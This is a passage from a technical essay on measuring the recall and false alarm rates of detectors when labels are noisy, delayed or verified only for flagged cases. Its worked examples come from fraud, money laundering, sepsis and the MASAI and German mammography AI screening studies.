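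Using the detector to correct the labels is worse. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) considers fraud that nobody has discovered yet, which the records list as legitimate. When a model flags such a case, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm, which inflates the measured false alarm rate. A company that believes this figure will set its threshold higher than necessary and let more fraud through.

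One way to correct the labels is to relabel the highest-scoring "legitimate" cases as fraud until the total matches the known fraud rate. This removes the model's real false alarms from the record, because the legitimate customers it wrongly relabels are the ones the model scores as suspicious. Tittelfitz proved that, among methods that match the known rate and make equally many relabelling errors, this one gives the lowest estimate of the false alarm rate and the highest estimate of recall. An alternative is to train separate models on different slices of the data and use their votes to decide which labels to change. The table gives the estimates for a model whose true false alarm rate was 1%, on account data from Amazon and on a public set of card payments with artificially added label errors.

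| Method of correcting the labels | Amazon accounts | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Relabelling by the model under test | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Vote of separate models | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The vote worked well on the card payments, but on Amazon's data it still made the false alarm rate look five times too low.

To measure recall on rare events, it is better to have people recheck every case labelled as an event, without seeing the detector's output. In the example of a million cases, this takes only 190 checks. If the reviewers are right, they remove the 100 false labels, and the perfect detector scores 100% on the remaining 90 events. The ten unlabelled events are much harder to find, because a random search of the other cases would find about one event per 100,000 cases checked. If those ten are unusually hard to see, recall measured on the other 90 will be too high.

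Evaluators can also have several experts label the same cases. Suppose a second team labels the million cases with the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Both teams will mark 81 of the events but almost no harmless cases, so a perfect detector will score nearly 100% if only cases marked by both teams count as events. If a mark from either team is enough, the list will contain 99 events and about 200 harmless cases, and the detector will score 33%. Requiring agreement is clearly better here, but it depends on the teams making different mistakes. If they share just 10 of their 100 wrong marks, the score falls to 89%. The events both teams mark also tend to be the obvious ones, which detectors find easily too. Using a senior expert does not remove the need for a second opinion. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a senior clinician's verdicts as free of error biases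 the error rates estimated for everyone else.

When the error rates of the labels are known, evaluators can correct the score instead of the labels. Let J be the share of cases that both the detector and the labels mark, a the share that the detector flags, and L the share that the labels mark. Rearranging the formula for scored recall gives

true recall = (J − g × a) / (L − g).

For the perfect detector, the correction gives the right answer, 100%. But L and g are both tiny and of similar size, so a small error in g has a large effect. If the evaluator estimates that the labels wrongly mark 0.005% of harmless cases, when the true rate is 0.01%, the corrected recall is 64%. If the estimate is 0.012%, the corrected recall is 129%. The correction also assumes that the detector and the labels err independently, so it would wrongly raise the score of a detector that shares its labels' errors.

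Published figures for label precision can mislead when the event is rarer than it was in the study. *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, a review, reports that the CDC definition of sepsis has a recall of 70%, a false alarm rate of 2% and a precision of 70%. In a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of only 42%.

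### Estimating errors from disagreement

Latent class models estimate error rates without any trusted label. They treat the true state of each case as unknown and use how often several imperfect tests agree. In a simple example, two detectors never raise false alarms. Detector A flags 80 fires, detector B flags 60, and 48 of these fires are flagged by both. If the detectors err independently, B's 60 fires are a fair sample for testing A, so A's recall is 48/60, or 80%. By the same reasoning, B's recall is 48/80, or 60%. This implies that there were 100 fires and that both detectors missed eight of them.

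False alarms add more unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests are still enough if investigators apply both to two populations. In each population, the results fall into four groups (both positive, only the first, only the second, neither), which give three independent proportions. Two populations give six, enough to solve for the six unknowns: two miss rates, two false alarm rates and two base rates. The method requires that the base rates differ, that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the tests err independently given the true state of a case.

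Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated base rates of 3% and 72%, and miss rates of 3.4% for the standard test and 3.1% for the new one. In another study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to these estimates. The agreement is a little surprising, because Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work differently, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests.

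The method can fail badly when tests share errors. Suppose that detectors A and B both find large fires easily and overlook small ones. They still flag 80 and 60 of the 100 fires, but they now have 57 in common. The calculation gives A a recall of 95% and implies that both detectors missed about one fire, when they actually missed 17.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to measure the effect of wrong assumptions about test errors. The simulations included four similar blood tests and a laboratory culture that erred independently of them. In one set, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. A model that assumed all the tests erred independently treated many of the culture's correct positives as false alarms, because negative blood tests outnumbered them. Its 95% interval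 for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time, compared with 97% for a model that allowed for shared misses. A model that treated the culture as perfect did even worse, and its intervals never contained the truth.

Keddie and colleagues recommend including shared errors in the model, even when researchers are unsure whether such errors exist. Researchers must still choose which tests may share errors and in which cases. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data on 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, the estimated recall of culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on that choice. Their most general model fitted best, but researchers cannot always choose a model by its fit. Subtil and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with different assumptions about shared errors fitted the same data equally well but gave different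 accuracy estimates. An argument for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of how the tests work, and it is hard to make when the detector and the labels rely on the same images.

### When the definition is unsettled

All these remedies assume that each case has a correct label, which is partly in doubt for sepsis. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave 94 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, the same five written cases, including each patient's outcome. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excluding one case designed to be obvious lowered it to 0.11. In one case, 34% of the physicians diagnosed septic shock, the most severe category, while 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident in using the sepsis definitions agreed with each other no more than the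 rest did.

The physicians' explanations suggest that they disagreed both about what was wrong with a patient and about what counts as severe sepsis. In the case just mentioned, most of the disagreement was about whether the patient had an infection, which a better test might settle. In another, the patient had a kidney infection and a kidney injury that cleared up with treatment. Of the 38 physicians who explained why they did not call this severe sepsis, 36 thought the organ damage was absent or too slight to qualify. More laboratory results would not resolve a disagreement about how much organ damage severe sepsis requires.

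Written rules can make labels consistent without settling which rule is right. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, trained reviewers of hospital charts agreed closely when applying either an older definition that requires organ dysfunction or Sepsis-3, with agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.87. The older definition covered 3.3% of patients and Sepsis-3 covered 2.9%, but without the organ dysfunction requirement the older definition covered 6.5%. *Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3* compared two definitions in 481 emergency patients with infections: 288 met Sepsis-2, 339 met Sepsis-3, and 259 met both. A detector that was perfect under Sepsis-2 would therefore have a recall of 76% under Sepsis-3.

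The choice of definition also affects the measured performance of real models. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions under three definitions of sepsis, by which 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of visits had the condition. The chance that the model ranked a visit with sepsis above one without it was 94%, 85% and 89% respectively.

As a practical test, evaluators can give two careful reviewers the same written rule and the full record. If the reviewers disagree about what happened, more evidence or another reviewer may help. If they agree about what happened but not about whether it counts, the concept is unsettled, and a majority vote would only hide that. Labels for deception by AI systems raise the same difficulty. When the concept is unsettled, evaluators have to either choose a definition that suits the detector's purpose and state it as part of the claim, or report results under each plausible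 definition. The assurance case for the wildfire detector takes the second approach and counts ambiguous fires in three ways. A claim tied to a definition may also no longer hold when the definition changes, even if the detector stays the same. The CDC definition that Dutta and colleagues used, for example, is already under revision.

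## Labels that arrive late or only for flagged cases

Many cases have no label yet, or never get one. In fraud and money laundering, a case gets a label only after someone notices and investigates it, which can take months and often never happens. Label delay is the time between a detector's decision and the label that could check it. Labels are selective when only some cases get them, often those the detector flagged. Evaluators can overcome delay by waiting, but waiting doesn't produce labels for cases that nobody investigates.

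### The life of a label

When a detector flags a card payment, an analyst can contact the customer and may have an answer within a day. When it doesn't, the bank depends on the customer to spot the charge and dispute it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that this takes days or weeks, and that payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more to evaluate it. Fraud that the customer never notices stays recorded as a legitimate payment.

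Money laundering rarely has a victim who would notice it on a bank statement. According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, analysts review the alerts, and if they cannot reasonably rule out laundering, the bank reports the client to the national financial intelligence unit, which may pass the case to the police. An internal escalation, a report or the closing of an account can each serve as a label. The association considers none of them a gold standard and warns that the later ones are not necessarily more accurate. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) note in *AMLGENTEX* that the reports often contain unverified suspicions rather than confirmed crimes. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, calls direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator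 of a report's value, but acknowledges that banks may get little or none.

Labels can be missing on either side of the alarm threshold. A bank that rejects an account application never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster, so it can't measure its false alarms. In money laundering detection, banks investigate little besides their alarms, which leaves them unable to measure their misses. The Dutch Banking Association says precision is usually the only measure banks can observe directly once a model is in use.

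### Why recent results look too good

Delay inflates recall because alarms get their labels sooner than misses do. Suppose 100 payments in a month are fraudulent. The detector catches 60, and analysts confirm them within days. Customers will eventually report the other 40, but have reported only 20 when the bank evaluates the month. The records then show 60 frauds caught out of 80, a recall of 75%, which will fall to 60% as the remaining reports arrive. If this happens every month, a chart of monthly recall will always appear to show a recent improvement.

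The bank can wait until the labels are complete, but then it learns only how the detector performed several months ago. It can also scale up the early reports. If half of all disputes usually arrive by this point and 20 misses have been reported, it can estimate 40 misses in total. This works only while customers keep reporting at the same speed.

Another option, proposed in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026), is to fill in missing labels with the model's own probabilities. A payment with a 2% probability of fraud counts as 0.02 of a fraud until its label arrives. In the paper's experiments, this recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and the false alarm rate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. For example, if the model gives each case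 of a new kind of fraud a probability of 0.1%, a thousand such frauds will count as one.

### How a detector shapes its own labels

Labelling only flagged cases can do more damage than labelling late. A simulation can show this because its designer knows the truth about every case. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated 1.56 million payments, of which 2,995 were criminal. A criminal payment was labelled only if an old rule-based system flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed, and just 14.5% met both conditions. The strongest new model caught 40 of the 44 labelled crimes in the test period, a recall of 91%. If 14.5% of the crimes in that period were also labelled, there were about 300 in all, and the model's true recall could be anywhere from 13% to 99%, depending on how many of the unlabelled crimes it caught.

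Selective labels can also lead a bank to choose the worse of two detectors. Suppose 1,000 clients launder money and the bank's current detector has exposed 400 of them. The bank tests two replacements on these records.

| | Labelled launderers caught (of 400) | Unlabelled launderers caught (of 600) | Scored recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement A | 380 | 20 | 95% | 40% |
| Replacement B | 300 | 300 | 75% | 60% |

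Replacement A looks much better because it resembles the detector that produced the labels. If the bank installs A and trains the next version on A's alarms, the 580 launderers that A misses will stay unlabelled, and the next test will favour a detector that also misses them.

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, studied a similar cycle using more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They imitated a common practice in which the bank counts every blocked application as fraud when it trains and tests the next model. The bank therefore leaves the legitimate applicants it blocked out of its false alarm rate. In each round, the researchers set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5% on these labels, but the rate on the true labels was much higher and reached 30% among older applicants.

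An organisation can also stop collecting the labels that would reveal its misses. FinCEN (2018), the US agency that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could raise. FinCEN says the caps made the bank miss thousands of suspicious transactions. The bank's own tests had indicated that it was missing such transactions, and its staff warned management of the risk, but the bank kept the caps and ended the tests. When an organisation stops finding its misses in this way, any recall figure that counts only known cases rises.

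### Correcting for partial verification

Medical researchers face the same problem, because doctors mostly reserve the biopsy that would settle a diagnosis for patients who screen positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients.

| | Screened | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
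| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan has a recall of 50/55, or 91%, and a false alarm rate of 25/60, or 42%. Both figures are wrong, because 75% of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 10% of those with normal scans.

The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, extends the result in each row to everybody in that row. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so the method assumes about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans had it, which implies 50 cancers among all 400. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected false alarm rate is 9%. In general, if a detector flags F cases and leaves U unflagged, and the checked cases in these groups contain target events at rates v and w,

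recall = (F × v) / (F × v + U × w).

When several tests influence who gets checked, researchers can apply the same reasoning to each combination of results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests. A bank with several detectors could do the same.

The correction assumes that the checked cases in each group resemble the unchecked ones. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states more exactly that disease may influence who gets checked only through the test result and other information that the researchers have recorded and included in the calculation. Suppose instead that doctors chose to check the 40 patients with normal scans because they looked ill, and nobody recorded this. The numbers in the table would be the same whatever the cancer rate among the other 360, but the true recall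 would be 93% if none of them had cancer and 41% if cancer was twice as common among them as among the 40.

In money laundering the premise is usually doubtful. The Wolfsberg Group recommends that banks look for misses among cases from other sources, such as referrals from branch staff. These leads are useful, but staff refer clients who seem suspicious, so banks learn little from them about clients who don't. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* defines recall over all *known* suspicious cases, so it excludes unknown ones.

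### Checks below the alarm threshold

A bank can make the premise true by drawing an audit sample, a set of cases selected at random with known probability, and having people check them whatever the detector's output. Banks call checking unflagged cases "below-the-line" testing, but many do it without random sampling. According to the Wolfsberg Group, they typically lower the threshold a little, for example by 10%, and examine the additional alerts. This finds frauds that score just below the threshold but gives no information about those with much lower scores.

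Random checks cover cases at every detector score, but they need very large samples. Suppose a detector has caught 200 frauds and left 1,000,000 payments unflagged, and analysts check 3,000 of the unflagged payments at random and find no fraud. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged payments may be fraudulent, which is about 1,000 payments. Recall could be as low as 200/1,200, or 17%. The analysts would have to check about 15,000 payments without finding a fraud to show that recall is at least 50%, and about 240,000 to show that it is at least 95%.

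Finding a single fraud changes the estimate sharply because each checked payment stands for 333 others. The Begg and Greenes correction gives a recall of 100% if the analysts find no fraud, 38% if they find one and 23% if they find two. The title of the medical paper with the biopsy example states that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every fraud they check. The Dutch Banking Association says that banks often simplify their reviews of sampled cases, for example by not contacting the client. If analysts recognise only half of the frauds in the sample, 2,000 frauds may remain undetected, and the lower limit on recall falls to 9%.

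The bank can use its analysts better by sampling more heavily where scores are higher. Suppose the detector has missed 100 frauds, and 80 of them are among the 10,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores. A uniform sample of 3,000 would probably find none of the 100. If the analysts instead check 2,000 of the 10,000 high-scoring payments and 1,000 of the other 990,000, they can expect to find about 16 frauds in the first group. Because they checked one in five of those payments, they would multiply 16 by five to estimate 80 missed frauds, which gives a recall of 71%, compared with the true figure of 67%.

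But this sampling plan weakens the guarantee. With only 1,000 checks in the low-scoring group, nearly 3,000 frauds could remain there even if the checks find none, and recall could be as low as 6%. The plan estimates misses better if fraud gets rarer as scores fall, but it is worse at ruling out a large number of frauds that the detector scores as ordinary. A bank that wants to do both also needs a large random sample of low-scoring cases.

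An audit sample is more expensive for blocked cases. To find out how many rejected applicants are honest, the bank would have to accept a random sample of them and bear the losses from the dishonest ones. Nobody would let a random sample of blocked cases proceed if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### Why old labels cannot bound current risk

Even a perfect audit sample describes the past, because its labels take time to arrive. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proved that no amount of such evidence can bound the current risk without an assumption about how the risk changes over time. Suppose a bank automatically approves some of today's payments, and has their scores, the results of earlier audits and every label that has arrived so far. These data are consistent with every payment approved today being legitimate, and also with every one being fraudulent.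 The bank would make the same decisions in either case, so a procedure that ever approves payments automatically can't guarantee any limit below 100% on the share of fraud among them.

The proof is simple, and it doesn't make the second world likely. Its practical use is that anybody who claims to know the current risk must say how much the risk could have changed since the labels were made. Deng turns this into a procedure. The bank audits a random share of cases, waits for the labels, and calculates an upper limit on the share of fraud among the payments it would approve. It then adds an allowance for change, and automates approval only if

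upper limit from audits + (allowed rise per day × average age of the labels in days) ≤ risk limit.

The guarantee requires the bank to set the model and candidate thresholds in advance, give every case in a group the same chance of being audited, choose the period of past evidence without looking at the errors in it, and state the allowance before seeing the results. The actual risk must also rise no faster than the allowance permits. If the bank is more likely to audit cases with higher scores, it needs a weighted version of the calculation.

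The number of audits needed rises quickly with the allowance for change. For a single threshold, a risk limit of 2% and 95% confidence, the bank needs 149 audits without a fraud if it allows for no change, 299 if the allowance takes up half of the limit, and 2,995 if the allowance takes up 95%. If the allowance equals the limit, no number of audits is enough. Deng's procedure requires more audits because it covers many thresholds and dates at once.

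Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets that already include the labels. Deng simulated audits by hiding the labels and revealing a random share of them after a delay of three periods. A period was a day for the e-commerce payments, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for the blockchain transactions.

| | Limit on fraud among approved cases | Share audited | Automated, no change allowed for | Reviewed by people, no change allowed for | Automated if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period |
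|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Blockchain transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. Raising the audit rate can reduce or increase review work. For the e-commerce payments, people reviewed 27% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, 23% at 10%, and 38% at 30%. At 5%, the bank had too little evidence to automate more cases, and at 30%, audits took up most of the effort.

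The high automation rates depend on the assumption that the risk of fraud does not change. On the first test day for the e-commerce payments, the bank had 6,643 audit labels with an average age of 15 days. They included 85 frauds, which gave an upper bound of 1.906% on the fraud rate, just under the 2% limit. The procedure approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, of which 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent. If the risk might have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the labels would no longer have supported the threshold it used for approvals.

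Nobody has a good way to choose the allowance. Deng tried to derive one from the earlier part of each dataset, but the labels were so sparse that the typical bound on the change between periods was 8 to 16 times the whole risk limit. Too small an allowance is dangerous. In simulations where the true risk was 5% above the limit, the procedure wrongly approved automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, up to 61% with half of it, and almost always with none.

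The procedure also limits the share of fraud among approved cases rather than the miss rate. Fraud made up 3.7% of all e-commerce payments and 1.4% of approved ones, but the bank approved so many payments that these still included roughly a third of all the fraud. The two measures differ far more when events are rarer. If 1 case in 100,000 is a target event, a bank could approve everything, missing every event, and easily stay below a limit of 0.1%. Showing that the rate among approved cases is at most half the base rate would take about 600,000 audits that find no events.

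### Monitoring without labels

While it waits for labels, a bank can monitor the data it already has, such as incoming payments and the scores the model gives them. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on the same e-commerce data, which cover 590,540 payments over 182 days. The study modelled periods of 30 to 180 days without new labels. It trained a simple model on the first 30 days and compared each of five later 30-day windows with that initial period. Three monitors tracked the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the scores and the model's uncertainty.

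Solozobov then altered the data artificially. The combined monitoring score departed from its normal course in all five windows when random noise was added to three of the inputs, and also when the noise was combined with label changes. It departed in none when a growing share of the frauds was relabelled as legitimate and the inputs were left alone. The score could not change in that case, because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's outputs, and both were the same as before. The test shows that such monitors cannot detect a change that affects only the labels, but it does not measure how often real changes in fraud leave the inputs alone.

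The successes are also less impressive than they look. The study counted a change as detected if the monitoring score differed from its value in the same window without the change, and a real bank has no unchanged copy of the month to compare with. The noise did little harm by itself, too. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.178 in the first window without noise and 0.179 with it, and in the last window 0.142 and 0.123. When noise and label changes came together, F1 fell to 0.041 in the last window, but the monitors were reacting only to the noise. When only the labels changed, F1 fell to 0.008 and the monitors showed nothing. (Part of both falls simply reflects how few frauds remained, since F1, like precision, depends on the base rate.)

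Monitoring inputs is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can reveal a broken data feed or a new group of customers within hours. A bank can use it to decide when to collect more labels, but a lack of alerts is poor evidence that the detector still works.

### Criminals who adapt

Fraudsters change their behaviour on purpose, and they benefit most from the changes that the bank is slowest to notice. Pombal and colleagues showed how this can change which model performs best. They added two artificial inputs that made fraud easy to recognise in one group of applicants during training, then made those inputs useless in the test period to simulate fraudsters adapting. The models that would have performed best without this adaptation were no longer the best, because they had relied on the two inputs and failed to learn other useful patterns.

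When fraudsters adapt, they weaken a different assumption behind each method. Estimates from early disputes assume that customers report at a steady speed, so a fraudster can defeat them with small charges that people notice late or never. The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that checked and unchecked cases with the same score are alike, but criminals try to avoid whatever makes investigators look. In Abolfadl's simulation, investigators confirmed evasive crimes at about half the rate of ordinary ones. Sampling at high scores assumes that missed frauds score higher than legitimate payments, but successful evaders score low. Input monitoring fails if fraudsters match the statistical profile of legitimate customers, as Solozobov describes.

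Random audits are harder to evade, because a criminal can't predict which payments the bank will check, but they still depend on an analyst recognising the crime. Östman and colleagues point out that each bank sees only its own part of the transaction network, so a scheme that runs through several banks may look innocent to an analyst at any one of them.

Audits can also be too slow to catch a sudden attack early. A steady rise in risk is a reasonable model of customers' changing habits, but a criminal group that finds a gap can use it heavily at once. With a three-day delay, the bank in Deng's example would automatically approve about 8,000 payments before the first audit label from a new scheme arrived. That label would be pooled with thousands from before the scheme began, so the measured risk would rise slowly even if the true risk had jumped. In practice, labels from disputes take weeks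 to arrive, and labels for money laundering may never arrive.

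## Comparison with current practice in medical screening

A health service that already screens for cancer can judge a new detector by whether screening with it misses more cancers than current practice does, even if the total number missed is unknown. Medicine has the best evidence for such comparative claims because doctors can randomly assign patients to the two practices and follow both groups for years.

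### Why true recall can stay unknown

Suppose a service randomly assigns women to the old or the new way of reading mammograms. Let D be the number of cancers per 1,000 women at screening, m the miss rate of a practice, and s the share of missed cancers that come to light during follow-up. In each group the service will see D × m × s missed cancers per 1,000 women, so the ratio between the groups is

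(D × m_new × s) / (D × m_old × s) = m_new / m_old.

If 24 missed cancers are later found under the new practice and 30 under the old, the new practice appears to miss a fifth fewer. That proportion is the same whether the true miss rates are 8% and 10% or 40% and 50%.

D and s cancel only if they are the same in both groups. Randomisation makes D the same on average. A fair comparison must also test the detector against the practice that the screening service actually uses. In a country where two radiologists read every image, outperforming a single radiologist is weak evidence that the detector improves on current practice.

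Follow-up must be equally long and thorough in both groups, because more missed cancers turn up with time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography AI with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI had a recall of 54% and the reader 44%. The comparison is fair in that respect because both had the same follow-up. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 74% that pairs of Swedish radiologists achieved in the MASAI trial, because the Swedish investigators followed women for only about two years and two readers catch more cancers than one.

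Finally, the detector must not influence whether anybody discovers and records a missed cancer. Counts of cancers found at screening do not meet this condition, because doctors mostly biopsy women the detector has flagged.

No trial can show that two practices are exactly equal, and failing to find a difference proves little, since a small trial can easily miss a large difference. Investigators therefore state in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. They accept the new practice only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of bad outcomes under the new practice to those under the old one lies below the margin.

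### Cancers that surface between screening rounds

Interval cancers come close to meeting this last condition, because a woman usually finds one through symptoms, regardless of the detector's score. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. The evidence arrives slowly. MASAI, for example, enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026.

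An interval cancer may have been missed at screening, but it may also have grown afterwards or been impossible to see on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the original images of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in 31% and none in the other 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 cases, radiologists classed 17% as clear misses, 41% as truly invisible, and the rest as showing only minimal signs.

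A 20% margin on the ratio of interval cancer rates allows a larger decline in the reading of visible cancers than it appears to, because interval cancers that were not visible at screening occur equally often in both groups and bring the ratio closer to 1. If only 31% of interval cancers are avoidable, a 20% rise in all interval cancers means a rise of about 65% in the avoidable ones.

### The MASAI trial

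The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden, most of them aged 40 to 74. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not, so this knowledge could not affect how soon they reported a lump.

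The table combines the 2025 results with the interval cancer rates that Gommers and colleagues published in 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for examination | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

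Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper limit was within the 20% margin. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

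The MASAI trial compared two screening procedures, not the software with a radiologist. Readers had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 39% of these women. The trial did not test letting the software decide alone. In the AI group, 368 women received standard reading, mostly because the software failed, but the investigators still counted them in that group. This made the two groups more alike and so made non-inferiority slightly easier to show, but these women were only 0.7% of the AI group.

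The MASAI investigators used one brand of software and one brand of X-ray machine, in a country that recalls few women for further tests. The software version also matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was almost unchanged, at 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one.

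Comparative claims also weaken when each new detector is compared only with the one before it. If a service replaces its detector four times and each version misses 20% more cases than the last, every change can fall within a 20% margin even though the miss rate has doubled. People may also get worse at the old practice once they rely on the new one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. It was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. A service can guard against both kinds of decline by comparing each new version with the original practice, as measured before AI was adopted.

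### Why finding more cancers is not proof of benefit

The rise in detection, MASAI's most quoted result, is weaker evidence of benefit than the interval cancer rate. Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. Treating them harms patients without benefiting them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

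Screening finds some cancers earlier without extending the patient's life. Suppose a tumour would be diagnosed from its symptoms in 2030 and kill the patient in 2034. If screening finds it in 2027 but earlier treatment does not help, she still dies in 2034, yet her recorded survival after diagnosis rises from four years to seven. The three added years are called lead time.

The interval cancer rates in MASAI correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening with AI, about 11 are matched by a fall in interval cancers. The other 65 or so are mostly cancers that would otherwise have been found at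 a later screening, or later still, or never.

These 65 cancers also raise the measured recall, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report a recall of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If AI had found only 11 more cancers, the ones that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, its recall would have been 76.9%. More than half of the reported gain therefore comes from cancers that had not surfaced in the control group by the end of follow-up, and a detector that found many harmless cancers would score well for the same reason.

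The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, with three cases in each group. Medium- and high-grade cancers confined to the ducts rose from 40 to 61. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 to 100. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the additional cancers a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but cancers whose earlier detection has no effect on survival also have these features. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. To separate overdiagnosis from lead time, investigators would have to follow both groups for many years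 and see whether the control group's total catches up.

### A large study of routine use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labelled more than half of all mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" warned radiologists when they were about to pass an image that the software rated as highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group, while radiologists found 20 cancers in images that the software had labelled normal.

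With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They also called back slightly fewer women. This study had more than four times as many participants as MASAI, but it did not randomise them, and the comparison was unfair. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram after they could see which images the software had labelled normal. Some read those images in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, so the control group received more of the suspicious cases.

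The team had to abandon its original analysis plan and instead weighted the data to balance the groups by radiologist and by the software's label. Before this adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers and made 44.5 call-backs per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 without AI. The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a higher call-back rate into a slightly lower one. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues ran the same analysis on a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). The check showed no obvious bias in the method, but it could not have ruled out a bias as large as half the reported gain.

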